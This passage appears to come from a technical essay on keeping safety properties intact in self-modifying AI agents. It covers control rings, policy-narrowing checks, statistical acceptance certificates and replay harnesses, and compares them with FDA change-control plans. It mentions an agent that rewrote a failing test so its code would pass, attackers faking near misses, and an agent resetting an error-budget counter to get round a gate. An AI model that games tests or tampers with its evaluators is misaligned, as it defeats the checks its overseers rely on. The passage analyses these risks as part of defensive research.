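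Writing the tests first prevents a developer or an agent from fitting them to existing code, but only if the system can't edit the tests later. Someone had written the 30 February test before the agent rewrote the date parser, and the agent changed the test. Antahkarana's policy improver can't edit the tests because the format for its proposals has no way to refer to them or to anything else that evaluates the proposals.

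The central invariant is that no action takes place without permission from a component called the control ring. The ring uses the kind of action and a risk score to return one of four verdicts: allow, notify, soft-block or hard-block. Only "allow" produces a token, which is valid for one particular action and can be used once.

### A checker that has to fail

Antahkarana is a Python package, so its invariants can't be part of its types as they are in L3M. Soni instead wrote a small model of the ring, the tokens and the supervisor that can stop an agent. A checker explores all 291 states that can be reached from the model's initial state. In all of them, no action happens without a matching token, no agent acts in a time step later than the one in which the supervisor stopped it, and no token works twice.

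A checker with a bug might report success whatever the model did. To rule this out, Soni made a broken version of the model for each of the three properties, in which the forbidden step is possible. The checker has to find the violation and return the shortest sequence of steps leading to it. That sequence was four steps long for the missing token, eight for the action after a stop and five for the reused token. The test suite checks for these violations, so a change that disabled the checker would make the suite fail. Later releases brought the number of broken models to 40, and the checker rejected all of them.

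Amazon's engineers did something similar when they kept broken versions of s2n to confirm that its proofs failed. The practice takes little work, and any project with an automatic checker could adopt it. But it shows only that the checker detects the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant. CertiBlock's checker had also passed its tests before an audit found eight changes it had wrongly accepted.

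### Whether the model matches the program

A check of all 291 states is evidence about Antahkarana only if the Python code behaves like the model. Soni tests this by replaying traces, step-by-step records of a run, through the model. If a trace contains a step the model doesn't allow, the build fails, and the developers have to correct the code or the model. Monitors in the running system also check the invariants on a sample of events.

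The model accepted one million synthetic traces, all legal by design, and rejected one that Soni had constructed to include an action without a token. Accepting the legal traces shows that the model isn't too strict, which matters because an overly strict model could miss states that the real program reaches. But it is little evidence that the program never does anything the model forbids. Better evidence would require traces from the program in use, preferably under unusual conditions such as a supervisor stopping an agent in the middle of an action. Even then, replay can reveal only mismatches that occur in a recorded run.

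L3M avoids this problem for its own code because the theorems are about that code. The problem remains where L3M depends on Git and Linux, whose behaviour it has to assume.

### Six more releases

Soni then released six more versions, adding features including a memory that can delete facts along with everything derived from them, an agent that uses several tools at once, a system for running many agents together, and a loop that improves the system's own abilities. The test collection grew from 122 tests to 563, all passing. Soni reports that the original six invariants held throughout, unmodified, and considers it most telling that one release added three features without needing a new invariant.

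This is limited evidence of preservation. Soni gives the core model 291 states both before and after the six releases. If the model didn't change, rerunning the checker on it couldn't have given a different result, however much the Python code had changed. The evidence about the code has to come from the tests and the replayed traces.

It is also unclear which six invariants held. Soni describes an exhaustive check, with a broken model, for only three properties. Two of these, stopping an agent and using a token once, aren't in the paper's list of six standing invariants. That list also includes writing tests before code, a rule for developers that no check of the model could establish.

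The self-improvement loop has a separate model of its acceptance rule, with 72 possible inputs. The rule requires a verified gain in accuracy and ignores the candidate's stated confidence. In one run on real hardware, a small model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70%. The rule rejected a candidate that had only become more confident and another that had become less accurate. Soni treats this as evidence that the rule works in practice, not proof that it always will.

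Soni also acknowledges that the model omits the learned component that assigns risk scores, that the checks are exhaustive only at a small scale, and that every result comes from Soni's own tests. Soni has planned a public challenge for outside attackers but reports no results from it.

### Accepting stricter policies automatically

Antahkarana can propose changes to its own policy, but only to thresholds and blocked kinds of action. Each proposal includes a prediction of its effect on recorded cases, and the system closes any proposal whose prediction is wrong. A change that makes the policy stricter can take effect automatically if it passes the tests, but a person has to approve any change that makes it looser. In Soni's demonstration, the system lowered its threshold for notifying someone from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59 after a series of near misses.

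The reasoning is that a mistaken restriction blocks something useful, whereas a mistaken permission may allow something harmful. This works only if a program can tell which changes are stricter.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give an exact definition. Progent restricts the tool calls an agent can make, and a language model updates the restrictions as the agent learns more about its task. Let $A(P)$ be the set of all calls that policy $P$ allows. A new policy $P'$ is a narrowing if

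$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

and any other change is an expansion, which requires approval. A solver decides the matter by looking for a call that $P'$ allows and $P$ doesn't.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a similar check for policies that control access to customers' accounts. In an example on the AWS Security Blog, the old policy lets people start and stop virtual machines tagged with their own names. The new policy drops the tag condition, so the check fails. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023), security teams can approve conforming changes automatically and look more closely at the rest. Both checks compare what the policies allow instead of their length, which matters because a policy can allow less after someone adds a condition and more after someone deletes a prohibition.

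#### Changes that are neither stricter nor looser

A new policy might block a thousand calls that the old one allowed, and allow one that the old one blocked. Neither policy's set of allowed calls contains the other's, so the new policy is neither stricter nor looser. Progent's definition classifies it as an expansion because the newly allowed call may be dangerous. Every update can be classified this way, but a person must then approve some changes that most people would call stricter. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in an agent's data, only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

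Progent reduced the attack success rate on that benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%. The system approved every expansion automatically in that test, so the result isn't evidence for the approval rule. The initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero.

Antahkarana has four verdicts, so a natural definition is that a policy is stricter if no action receives a more lenient verdict than before:

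$$v_{new}(a) \ge v_{old}(a) \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

where the verdicts run from "allow" up to "hard-block". Lowering the notification threshold from 0.80 to 0.59 meets this definition as long as the risk scores stay the same. But a learned component assigns the scores, and it could change as well. Suppose it used to give an action a score of 0.85 and an updated version gives it 0.55. The old policy would have notified someone about this action, and the new one wouldn't, even though its threshold is lower. A system that compares only thresholds therefore has to keep the scoring component fixed, or treat any change to it as a possible loosening. Progent would face the same difficulty if an update to a tool made an already permitted call do more.

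#### Harm from a stricter policy

Shi and colleagues call narrowing safe because it only removes permissions. They are right about properties that must hold whichever permitted calls the agent makes. For example, if no permitted sequence of calls can delete the customer database, removing some of those calls won't make deletion possible.

Letting a strictly narrower policy take effect without approval isn't correct for a property that requires something to happen. Suppose an agent maintains a group of servers by taking one out of service each night, installing updates and putting it back. A policy update then removes the permission to put servers back, perhaps because the call to do so appeared in a report of a near miss. The new policy is strictly narrower, so it takes effect without approval, and every night the agent takes another server out of service without returning it. The old policy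 also allowed the agent to leave servers out of service, but the agent had no reason to do so.

More notifications can also make each one less useful. If risk scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.59 would raise the share of actions that trigger a notification from 20% to 41%. Eisenach and colleagues cite a finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which suggests many people already give such prompts little thought.

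These effects can build up in Antahkarana because the system can tighten its policy by itself but needs a person to loosen it. One of its tests compares missed risks and false alarms on recorded cases, which should stop some excessive restrictions, but it can't stop those that block only actions missing from the recordings. Soni reports that false evidence could not make the improver propose a change outside the policy rules. But a needless restriction is within those rules, so an attacker who could fake near misses might get the system to block its own useful work.

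Protective changes sometimes cause serious failures. Cloudflare (2025) reported an outage of about 25 minutes that affected customers accounting for about 28% of the web traffic it handles. It began while engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. The new blocking rules don't seem to have been the direct cause. According to TechInformed, the engineers had already introduced them before changing an internal tool for testing such rules. The outage therefore isn't an example of a stricter rule doing harm, but it does show that protective changes still need the usual checks.

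A project could keep automatic tightening and still prevent the server agent's failure by listing the calls that must remain available. If $M$ is the set of those calls, the system would accept a new policy without approval only when

$$M \subseteq A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

The solver that checks the second part could also check the first. For the server agent, $M$ would include putting a server back into service. Someone would have to write and maintain that list, and the agent should not be able to shorten it.

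## Statistical certificates and replayed cases

A solver can work out exactly which calls a policy allows, but not whether a reworded prompt or a retrained model will make an agent better at fixing bugs. To judge that, developers have to run the old and new versions on some tasks and infer how they would do on others. The result may be a certificate with a known chance of error, or a record that certain cases still work.

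### Why a higher score isn't enough

Many self-modifying systems keep a change whenever it raises the score on a small set of tasks. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small language models with an editable prompt. Another model proposed one edit per round, and the score came from the same 40 problems every time. When no large improvement was available, the rule adopted 13 to 21 edits per run. On fresh problems, 72% to 100% of those edits did not help, and one model lost 4.9 points of accuracy.

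Two equally good prompts will often get different scores on 40 problems by chance. A system that tries hundreds of edits will therefore keep some that scored higher only by luck.

PACE replaces the rule with a series of bets. The old and new versions attempt the same problems, and the program ignores any problem on which both succeed or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version succeeds, and halves it whenever only the old version does. If the new version is no better, each bet is fair at best, so the stake's expected value never rises above 1 and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. PACE adopts the edit if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row or a longer mixed sequence.

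A test like this is anytime-valid, meaning its error limit holds however often someone checks the results and whenever they stop. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if someone keeps checking the results and stops at the first favourable one.

In runs where no large improvement was available, PACE adopted almost no edits. But its 5% limit applies to each edit separately, so a system that tried 100 useless edits could still adopt five of them on average.

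### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance of error over a whole run. Their title refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The statistical version, SGM, accepts a certificate with a small chance of error in place of the proof. Each attempt to replace the incumbent has four steps:

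1. The system chooses a candidate, using any earlier results it likes. It then freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
2. It reserves an error allowance for this attempt and records it permanently before seeing any new results.
3. It draws fresh tasks at random and scores both versions on each one.
4. It commits the candidate only if the test passes at the reserved level. Otherwise the incumbent stays. The system has used up the allowance in either case.

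The candidate must be final before the agent sees the test tasks. If the agent could still adjust the candidate, it would fit the candidate to those tasks, and the test would no longer measure how the candidate does on others.

For attempt number $k$, one suitable allowance is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)},$$

where $\delta$ is the error budget for the whole run. With $\delta = 0.05$, the first attempt gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth about 0.00045. Because $\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}$, the first $K$ allowances add up to $\delta\left(1 - \frac{1}{K+1}\right)$. The total stays below $\delta$ however many attempts there are, so nobody has to fix the number in advance.

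Let $H_k$ be the event that candidate $k$ is no better than the incumbent, and $A_k$ the event that the system adopts it. A valid test keeps the probability of both happening to at most $\alpha_k$. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound, so

$$\Pr\Big(\bigcup_k (H_k \cap A_k)\Big) \le \sum_k \Pr(H_k \cap A_k) \le \sum_k \alpha_k \le \delta.$$

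The attempts don't have to be independent, which is essential here because each candidate depends on what the system adopted or rejected before it. If the scoring rule and the mix of tasks also stay the same, there is at least a 95% probability that every adopted change raises the system's true average score.

SGM can use a betting test like PACE's, but the stake has to reach $1/\alpha_k$, which is 40 on the first attempt, 120 on the second and 2,200 on the tenth. With PACE's bets, reaching those values takes 10, 12 and 19 straight wins.

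#### How many tasks a certificate needs

Suppose a candidate's true gain is $\mu$, and its developers want the test to accept it with probability at least $1 - \beta$. For a test with a fixed number of pairs $n$, Wu and colleagues show that it is enough to have

$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

By this formula, detecting a gain of 0.02 with 90% probability takes about 68,700 pairs on the second attempt. The shrinking allowance raises this number slowly, from about 59,100 on the first attempt to 92,100 on the tenth. The size of the gain matters far more, since halving it to 0.01 quadruples the number of pairs, to about 275,000 on the second attempt.

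The formula gives a sufficient number of pairs, but a much smaller number is often enough. It assumes only that each difference in score lies between −1 and 1. If every result is either right or wrong, and the candidate alone is right on 3% of tasks and the incumbent alone on 1%, the gain is again 0.02. But a test that counts only the tasks where they disagree needs roughly 1,400 pairs.

### What the certificate achieved in experiments

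Wu and colleagues first used a problem small enough that they knew the true effect of every change. A program estimated the integrals of 36 functions, and its score was the share it got right to within 0.001. It could change only how finely it divided each function, choosing from seven settings. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each. Every proposal first went through a quick screening on eight pairs, and under two of the rules it then had to pass a proper test on up to 1,024 more.

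| Acceptance rule | Runs that adopted a non-improving change | Final score | Pairs evaluated per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a separate 5% test each time | None | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then SGM | None | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | None | 47.2% | 0 |

SGM eliminated the errors observed with screening alone but used about 8.9 times as many evaluations. The separate 5% tests also eliminated them, with slightly fewer evaluations than SGM, so this experiment supports testing candidates properly but gives no reason to prefer an error budget for the whole run. Finding no errors in 2,000 runs is also consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.2%.

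The gain in final score was under two points, although every run with an error under screening alone included at least one harmful change. Later proposals presumably undid most of the damage, but that would not help much in a system where a bad change deletes data before anyone reverses it. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate integrals, screening alone made no errors and reached the same final score as SGM, which used about three times as many evaluations.

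The budget made more difference in simulations with many useless proposals. Separate 5% tests accepted at least one non-improving change in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% for SGM. But nearly all the errors that SGM avoided were changes with no effect. SGM also accepted fewer useful changes. When the largest possible gain was 0.10, it accepted about 0.3 per run, compared with about 1.3 for the separate tests. This was partly because of the small allowances, but the betting test was also poorly suited to such small gains.

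#### One commit and one refusal

Wu and colleagues then applied the protocol to an image classifier, using ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. They trained a model, continued training three copies of it at different learning rates, and chose the copy that did best on a development set. The original model and the chosen copy each classified 25,000 images, drawn at random with replacement from a separate pool of about 50,000.

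On the first attempt, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the incumbent on 954, a gain of 11.9 percentage points, and the system committed the candidate. It then trained three more copies from the new incumbent. The best of them had gained 0.4 points on the development set, but it won 401 draws and lost 405 in the confirmation test, so the system kept the incumbent.

The two tests took about half a minute each, compared with about four hours of training. The first change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4% on 12,804 images that had played no part in any decision. The rejected candidate was only 0.04 points more accurate than its parent, so rejecting it lost little.

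The run shows that the protocol works with a real model, but two attempts are too few to test an error rate. Separate 5% tests would have led to the same two decisions. The certificate also covers only the pool of 50,000 images. A system that kept learning from the results on that pool could improve there without improving on new photographs.

The paper includes older experiments in which the system reportedly accepted changes to an image classifier and to a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. The published graphs don't support accepting these changes, because the lower limits on the gain were below zero. In the revised version, Wu and colleagues no longer count the changes as certified improvements.

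### What a gate can and can't achieve

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, an agent architecture developed at JPMorgan Chase. SEA keeps its language model fixed and lets the agent edit its harness, which is the prompts, tools and other code around the model. One of its acceptance tests builds on SGM. Sengupta points out that an acceptance test can't select a good solution if the model never produces one for some kind of problem, so SEA also includes methods for generating and checking more solutions.

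Sengupta derives no new error bounds. The known bounds assume that tasks and tests come from outside the system, but a self-modifying agent can influence both. For example, an edit might change which tasks people give the agent. SEA's gate subtracts an estimate of such effects from the measured gain, but the safety of this combination remains a conjecture. Sengupta left the gate out of the live experiments because it took too long to run. SEA solved four or five more of 52 programming problems than a comparison version did, but that result is not evidence for or against the gate.

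Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, do prove new results. They divide a candidate's effect into two parts. Let $Z$ be the share of runs in which the current agent fails, $L$ the candidate's contribution to the overall score from tasks the agent was failing, and $D$ the average size of the change on tasks where it was succeeding. Then

$$\text{overall gain} \ge L - (1 - Z)D.$$

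Cai and colleagues' rule requires a minimum $L$ and a maximum $D$, with enough margin for measurement error. If the agent fails 20% of the time and the rule allows $D$ to reach 0.05, then $L$ must exceed 0.04, so the candidate has to repair more than a fifth of the failures. Each accepted change has a guaranteed gain, and they prove that these gains add up over a run with high probability, even though later changes depend on earlier ones.

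The rule also has a performance ceiling. As the agent improves, fewer failures remain to be repaired, but the rule still allows for the full permitted damage from every candidate. With the same limit of 0.05, once an agent succeeds on more than about 95% of tasks, the rule rejects every further change, even with perfect measurements. Cai and colleagues avoid this ceiling with another rule that subtracts the losses measured for each candidate.

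Measurement also gets harder as the agent's score approaches perfect. In the worst case, any reliable procedure needs a number of runs at least proportional to $1/u$, where $u$ is the gap between the agent's score and a perfect one. Reducing the gap from 10% to 1% makes this minimum ten times as large.

Cai and colleagues examined 288 proposed changes to an agent that solves data-science problems. The acceptance rule, which used only 48 validation tasks in each setting, accepted two. In additional runs, between 26% and 39% of the proposals appeared to meet the targets, depending on how the agent had generated them. One rejected proposal had appeared to add 15 points by repairing failures, but the rule required 5, and the sample was so small that the true gain could have been below 4. The additional runs later confirmed that this proposal was an improvement.

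A system with a fixed error budget may eventually stop changing. Wu and colleagues prove that if each attempt uses at most a fixed number of yes-or-no results, and the error allowances for all attempts have a finite sum, the system will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes. Their proof doesn't establish when it will stop, and a system that collects more evidence for later attempts may avoid this limit. Starting a new budget would also let the system continue, but the original guarantee would no longer cover the whole run.

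### An average gain can include losses

SGM's main weakness as preservation evidence is that it certifies an average. Suppose a new date parser fixes errors on 2.1% of all inputs but introduces errors on another 0.1%, all of them impossible dates such as 30 February. The net gain is 0.02. In a test with 68,700 pairs, the new parser would win about 1,440 and lose about 70, and SGM would almost certainly accept it. The certificate would be correct even though the parser no longer reliably rejects impossible dates. The 70 losses would appear in the test data, but the test subtracts them from the wins.

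The first image classifier was right on about 8,370 of the 12,804 held-out images, and its replacement got 466 of those wrong, or about one in 18. The experiment didn't require any particular image to stay right, so these losses aren't a flaw in it. Wu and colleagues say that their result covers only the certified target and doesn't limit rare, severe losses.

Cai and colleagues propose a rule that evaluates tasks that used to succeed separately, but it averages over them, so a limit of 0.05 would allow one previously reliable task in 20 to fail every time.

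#### Separate requirements for separate groups

*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a certificate of preservation. Its method, BranchCert, can require a gain on one group of tasks and limit the loss on others. In the main experiment, the language model Qwen3.5-9B rewrote its own system prompt, the instructions it receives before each task. A candidate prompt had to gain at least two percentage points on mathematics problems and lose no more than two on general-knowledge questions.

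Each round compared eight candidates with the current prompt. BranchCert reads the scores in a random order and stops as soon as it can accept a candidate or conclude that none qualifies. It spreads a 5% error limit over all the rounds. Wang and colleagues recorded 48 complete rounds and replayed the method on them in different orders. Its verdicts were always right, and it needed 19.4% of the scores on average. No candidate qualified in 41 of the rounds. A gate that tried each candidate on three mathematics problems and a small control sample, as some practical systems do, accepted an unqualified candidate in 57.8% of the replays.

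Adding requirements doesn't use up more of the allowance for wrong acceptances. An unqualified candidate violates at least one requirement, and BranchCert can accept it only by wrongly concluding that it meets that requirement. But each added requirement gives a good candidate another chance to be rejected by bad luck. If a good candidate has a 99% chance of passing each of 100 independent requirements, it has a 37% chance of passing them all.

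The permitted loss can't be zero, because when a change leaves some behaviour exactly as it was, no sample can rule out a very slight loss. A small permitted loss lets such a change pass the test, but over many accepted changes, small losses can add up to a gradual decline of the kind Feng and colleagues studied in approved medical algorithms. This didn't happen in BranchCert's experiment, where general-knowledge accuracy on fresh questions rose by 0.4 points on average.

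Even when some loss of performance on earlier tasks is allowed, the choice of test can determine whether a system learns at all. In *When Validation Stops Learning*, Ma and Wu (2026) simulated an agent that learned a series of pushing tasks and had to show that it could still do the earlier ones. With 2,000 trials per stage, a test based only on the range of possible scores accepted no updates. A test that compared the old and updated versions trial by trial accepted 31.6%, because it needs less data when the versions rarely disagree. An agent that rehearsed old tasks and accepted every update still learned better than agents using either test.

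### Replaying cases that used to work

A gate can check individual cases instead of averaging over many tasks. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness that does this for agents that write their own rules. When an agent's scores stall or drop during a task, the harness notifies it, and the agent writes a rule meant to prevent the problem, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action". The rule takes effect provisionally while the harness tests it.

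To test a rule, the harness replays up to three sessions in which the agent failed in a similar way, and up to two protected cases. A protected case is a recorded session in which some aspect of the agent's work scored well. The scores run from 0 to 1 and cover aspects such as completing the task, choosing the right tools and calling them correctly.

Let $\Delta_j(s)$ be the change in score $j$ when the harness replays session $s$ with the new rule. It keeps the rule only if

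$$\Delta_{target}(s) \ge 0.05 \text{ for at least one failure case } s,$$

$$\Delta_j(s) > -0.05 \text{ for every score } j \text{ and every replayed session } s.$$

An improvement in one score can't make up for a drop in another. If the old and new date parsers went through a test like this, with 30 February as a protected case, the harness would reject the new one however fast it was.

Tayebati and colleagues ran the harness with four models on three benchmarks: everyday tasks in simulated apps (AppWorld), command-line work (Terminal-Bench) and customer service (τ²-bench). The harness used replays to decide whether to keep each of about 800 rules, and it rejected 383. Of those, 211 had improved the failure they were written for but damaged something that had worked. A gate that checked only whether a rule fixed its target would have kept all 211. In one case, the task-completion score fell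 by 0.60.

It is hard to say how often such damage occurs. The harness replayed at most two protected cases per test and didn't choose them for relevance, so it must have missed some, but chance could also have produced some of the 211. The harness compares each replay with the original session's score, and agents vary from run to run. Because it chose failure cases that had scored badly and protected cases that had scored well, some failures would improve and some successes would get worse even if it replayed them with no new rule. Replaying every session both with and without the rule, as SGM's paired comparisons do, would separate the rule's effect from this variation. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how consistent repeated replays are.

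When the harness can't replay a session, it monitors the agent's next three sessions and keeps the rule if the problem stops or occurs less often. This trial has no protected cases, so it can't detect damage elsewhere. Terminal-Bench doesn't support replays, and the harness kept all 70 rules that agents wrote there.

Agents with the harness completed more of their work on average in all 16 combinations of model and task set, though only two of the differences were clearly larger than chance would explain. Total spending on models was 1.72 times as high. Tayebati and colleagues didn't test a version that keeps every rule immediately, so the gains might come entirely from the rules, not the gate.

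### When accepted changes add up to a decline

One of the 16 combinations got worse as its rules accumulated. With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, the harness raised the average score by 0.017 over the first quarter of the tasks but lowered it by 0.016 over the last quarter. The average number of active rules had grown from 13 to 70, and every active rule decided by the gate had passed its own test. The rules may have given conflicting advice, or their text may have filled the context and distracted the model. Tayebati and colleagues had data over time for five combinations, and the harness's advantage shrank in two and grew in three.

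The harness has a guard against this kind of decline. It replays every stored case with all the active rules in force, and reports a failure if any score on any case has dropped by 0.05 or more. Tayebati and colleagues give three reasons why it could not have caught this decline:

- The guard replays only sessions in which something had gone wrong, whereas the decline was measured over all tasks.
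- It looks for a large drop on a single case, and this was a small drop spread over many.
- A replay may not reproduce which rules the agent looked up while working, so it can miss the effect of having too many to choose from.

SGM is better suited to detecting a small drop spread over many tasks. It compares each candidate's average score with that of an incumbent that already contains all the accepted rules, so if a new rule crowds out useful ones, the harm lowers the candidate's score. But detecting differences this small would take far more than the five sessions the harness replays for each rule.

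Changes that are harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one update adds Bob to the group of people who may use an agent's stored bank accounts, and another saves a new account in the agent's memory. Together, the updates give Bob access to the new account.

Zhang and colleagues looked for such failures among updates that agents had produced in ordinary use, with no attacker involved. They considered only pairs in which each update was safe alone and kept the agent useful. On the banking tasks of AgentDojo, 22 of 157 such pairs were unsafe together, and on a broader benchmark, 19 of 1,243 were. They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together, although each update and each pair in the set was safe.

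Testing every combination of updates soon becomes impractical, since 70 updates form 2,415 pairs and 54,740 sets of three. A guard that retests the complete current version avoids this problem, because only one combination is in use at a time. But it will find an unsafe combination only if a stored case triggers the failure, for example by having Bob ask for the new account.

### Combining error bounds with protected cases

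SGM limits the chance of a wrong acceptance over a whole run, but only for a single metric. The Self-Healing Harness checks several scores on each case and lets none of them fall, but it does not limit how often it accepts a harmful rule. If a rule breaks 10% of the tasks that used to work, two protected cases chosen at random would both miss the damage 81% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 29 cases, or 299 if the rule broke only 1% of tasks.

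A requirement that somebody can state in advance calls for a fixed test rather than random sampling. If the date parser must reject 30 February, its developers can make that a protected case and run it on every candidate. For an agent whose behaviour varies, they would have to run the case many times and decide what failure rate they can accept. Sampling is more useful for behaviour that nobody thought to list, and there BranchCert's separate limits for groups of tasks are more informative than a single overall average. An acceptance rule could require both kinds of evidence, and neither paper's method prevents this.

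Both methods depend on an evaluator that scores correctly. In early runs of the harness, the language models that scored the agents marked them down for using the harness's own tools. This complaint appeared in 14% of the explanations that Tayebati and colleagues sampled, and in 0.17% after they changed the scoring instructions. A statistical certificate would not have revealed the problem, because it takes the scores as given.

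Both papers also assume that the system can't interfere with the evaluator. In SGM, the evaluator, access to the test data, the code that checks certificates and the record of the error budget all belong to a protected layer that no candidate may change. Wu and colleagues say that changing this layer needs a separate justification, which a certificate issued under the old rules can't provide. Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent can't edit the evaluator, the gate, the stored cases or the record of accepted rules, and that it isn't trying to get around them.

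The agent that rewrote the date parser's failing test would break either assumption, and much smaller edits could too. SGM's guarantee depends on a counter that records how many attempts the system has made. An agent that could reset the counter to 1 before each attempt would have an allowance of 0.025 every time. If the tests were independent, the chance of adopting at least one of 40 useless candidates could then be as high as 64%, even though each test was valid at the level it used.

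## Medical device software: changes authorised in advance

SGM and the Self-Healing Harness use acceptance rules that their developers chose, but medical device manufacturers in the United States need a regulator's agreement. They generally have to submit a change to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making it if it could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for machine-learning software, which manufacturers want to retrain as they collect more patient data.

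A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review such changes in advance. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, listing the changes it intends to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without asking again, as long as it follows the plan, which serves as the acceptance rule for those changes.

Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. The provision, in title 21 of the U.S. Code, covers all medical devices and leaves most of a plan's contents to the FDA. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) contains the agency's recommendations for AI. It replaced a version from December 2024 and keeps its three-part structure. Manufacturers don't have to follow the guidance, but they must follow a plan once it is authorised. A device that departs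 from its plan generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, according to *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the earlier version by the consultancy Innolitics. The FDA can then seek to have the device seized or seek an injunction.

Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised plans through all three of its main review routes. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025. Plans are optional and that total includes devices without them, so it is only an upper limit on the number with plans.

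### What a plan contains

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. In its December 2024 text, the FDA recommends keeping this list to a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining a model on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adapting a device to a group of patients for whom there was previously too little data. The description also covers how often updates will happen and whether every device gets the same update or some hospitals get their own.

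FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, describes a hypothetical imaging system that highlights tissue that may be cancerous and is used with a drug that patients take beforehand. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to work faster, provided that sensitivity (the share of real cases detected) and specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) stay above a set level. A retrained version processes images 20% faster and performs as well as the original, so the manufacturer can release it without a new submission. The manufacturer then wants to change the dose of the drug. The plan doesn't mention doses, and the change could affect safety, so this version needs a new submission.

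The second part, the modification protocol, contains the rules for producing evidence. For every planned change, it covers four subjects:

- **Data.** The manufacturer must keep test data separate from the data it uses to build the model, and explain how it prevents developers from seeing the test data and anyone from tampering with it. The test patients should resemble those the device is for, and should generally come from different hospitals than the training data.
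- **Retraining.** The protocol identifies which parts of the software may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data.
- **Performance.** The manufacturer sets the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance. It compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version.
- **Updating.** The protocol explains how the manufacturer will install the change, inform users, revise the label and watch for problems afterwards.

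The performance tests must show both the intended improvement and that the device still meets any other specification the change might affect, which makes them preservation evidence in the full sense. If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release it. The manufacturer may run the test again only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable when a scanner was faulty, but a manufacturer that found such a cause after every failure would get extra chances to pass by luck. An error budget like SGM's would count those attempts.

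In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes. It compares the original device with a version containing each change alone, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. This addresses the problem Zhang and colleagues found in agents, where updates that were safe separately were sometimes unsafe together. It is feasible here because a short list of planned changes has few combinations.

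The FDA also considers plans in which software installs updates without human intervention. It regards these as more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit how much an automatic update can change. It gives no general formula for those limits and encourages manufacturers to discuss them with the agency before applying for authorisation.

A manufacturer that wants to change the plan itself generally needs a new submission. The FDA's authorisation letter lists the plan's title and version number, so a manufacturer can't loosen an acceptance criterion and then release an update under the looser version.

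### An update to a lung-scan reader

Fibresolve is a real device with such a plan. It analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The first version used only the scan. The second adds a model that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If any of these is missing, the software uses the first version.

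Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom are from the manufacturer, IMVARIA, report the evidence for this change in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan required the new version to meet the targets set for the original, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. The new version also had to be non-inferior to the first, meaning the results had to rule out a loss of 10 percentage points or more on either measure.

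| | First version | Second version | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both intervals lie well above −10, so the new version passed. The evidence that it is better than the old version is weaker. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and the reported percentages imply that the new version was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine.

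A 10-point margin is wide for a device that detects 41% of cases. In principle, a version that detected only 32% could pass the test, although with 83 cases it rarely would. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues based the margin on the uncertainty in the first version's results, which could not rule out a true sensitivity of 31%.

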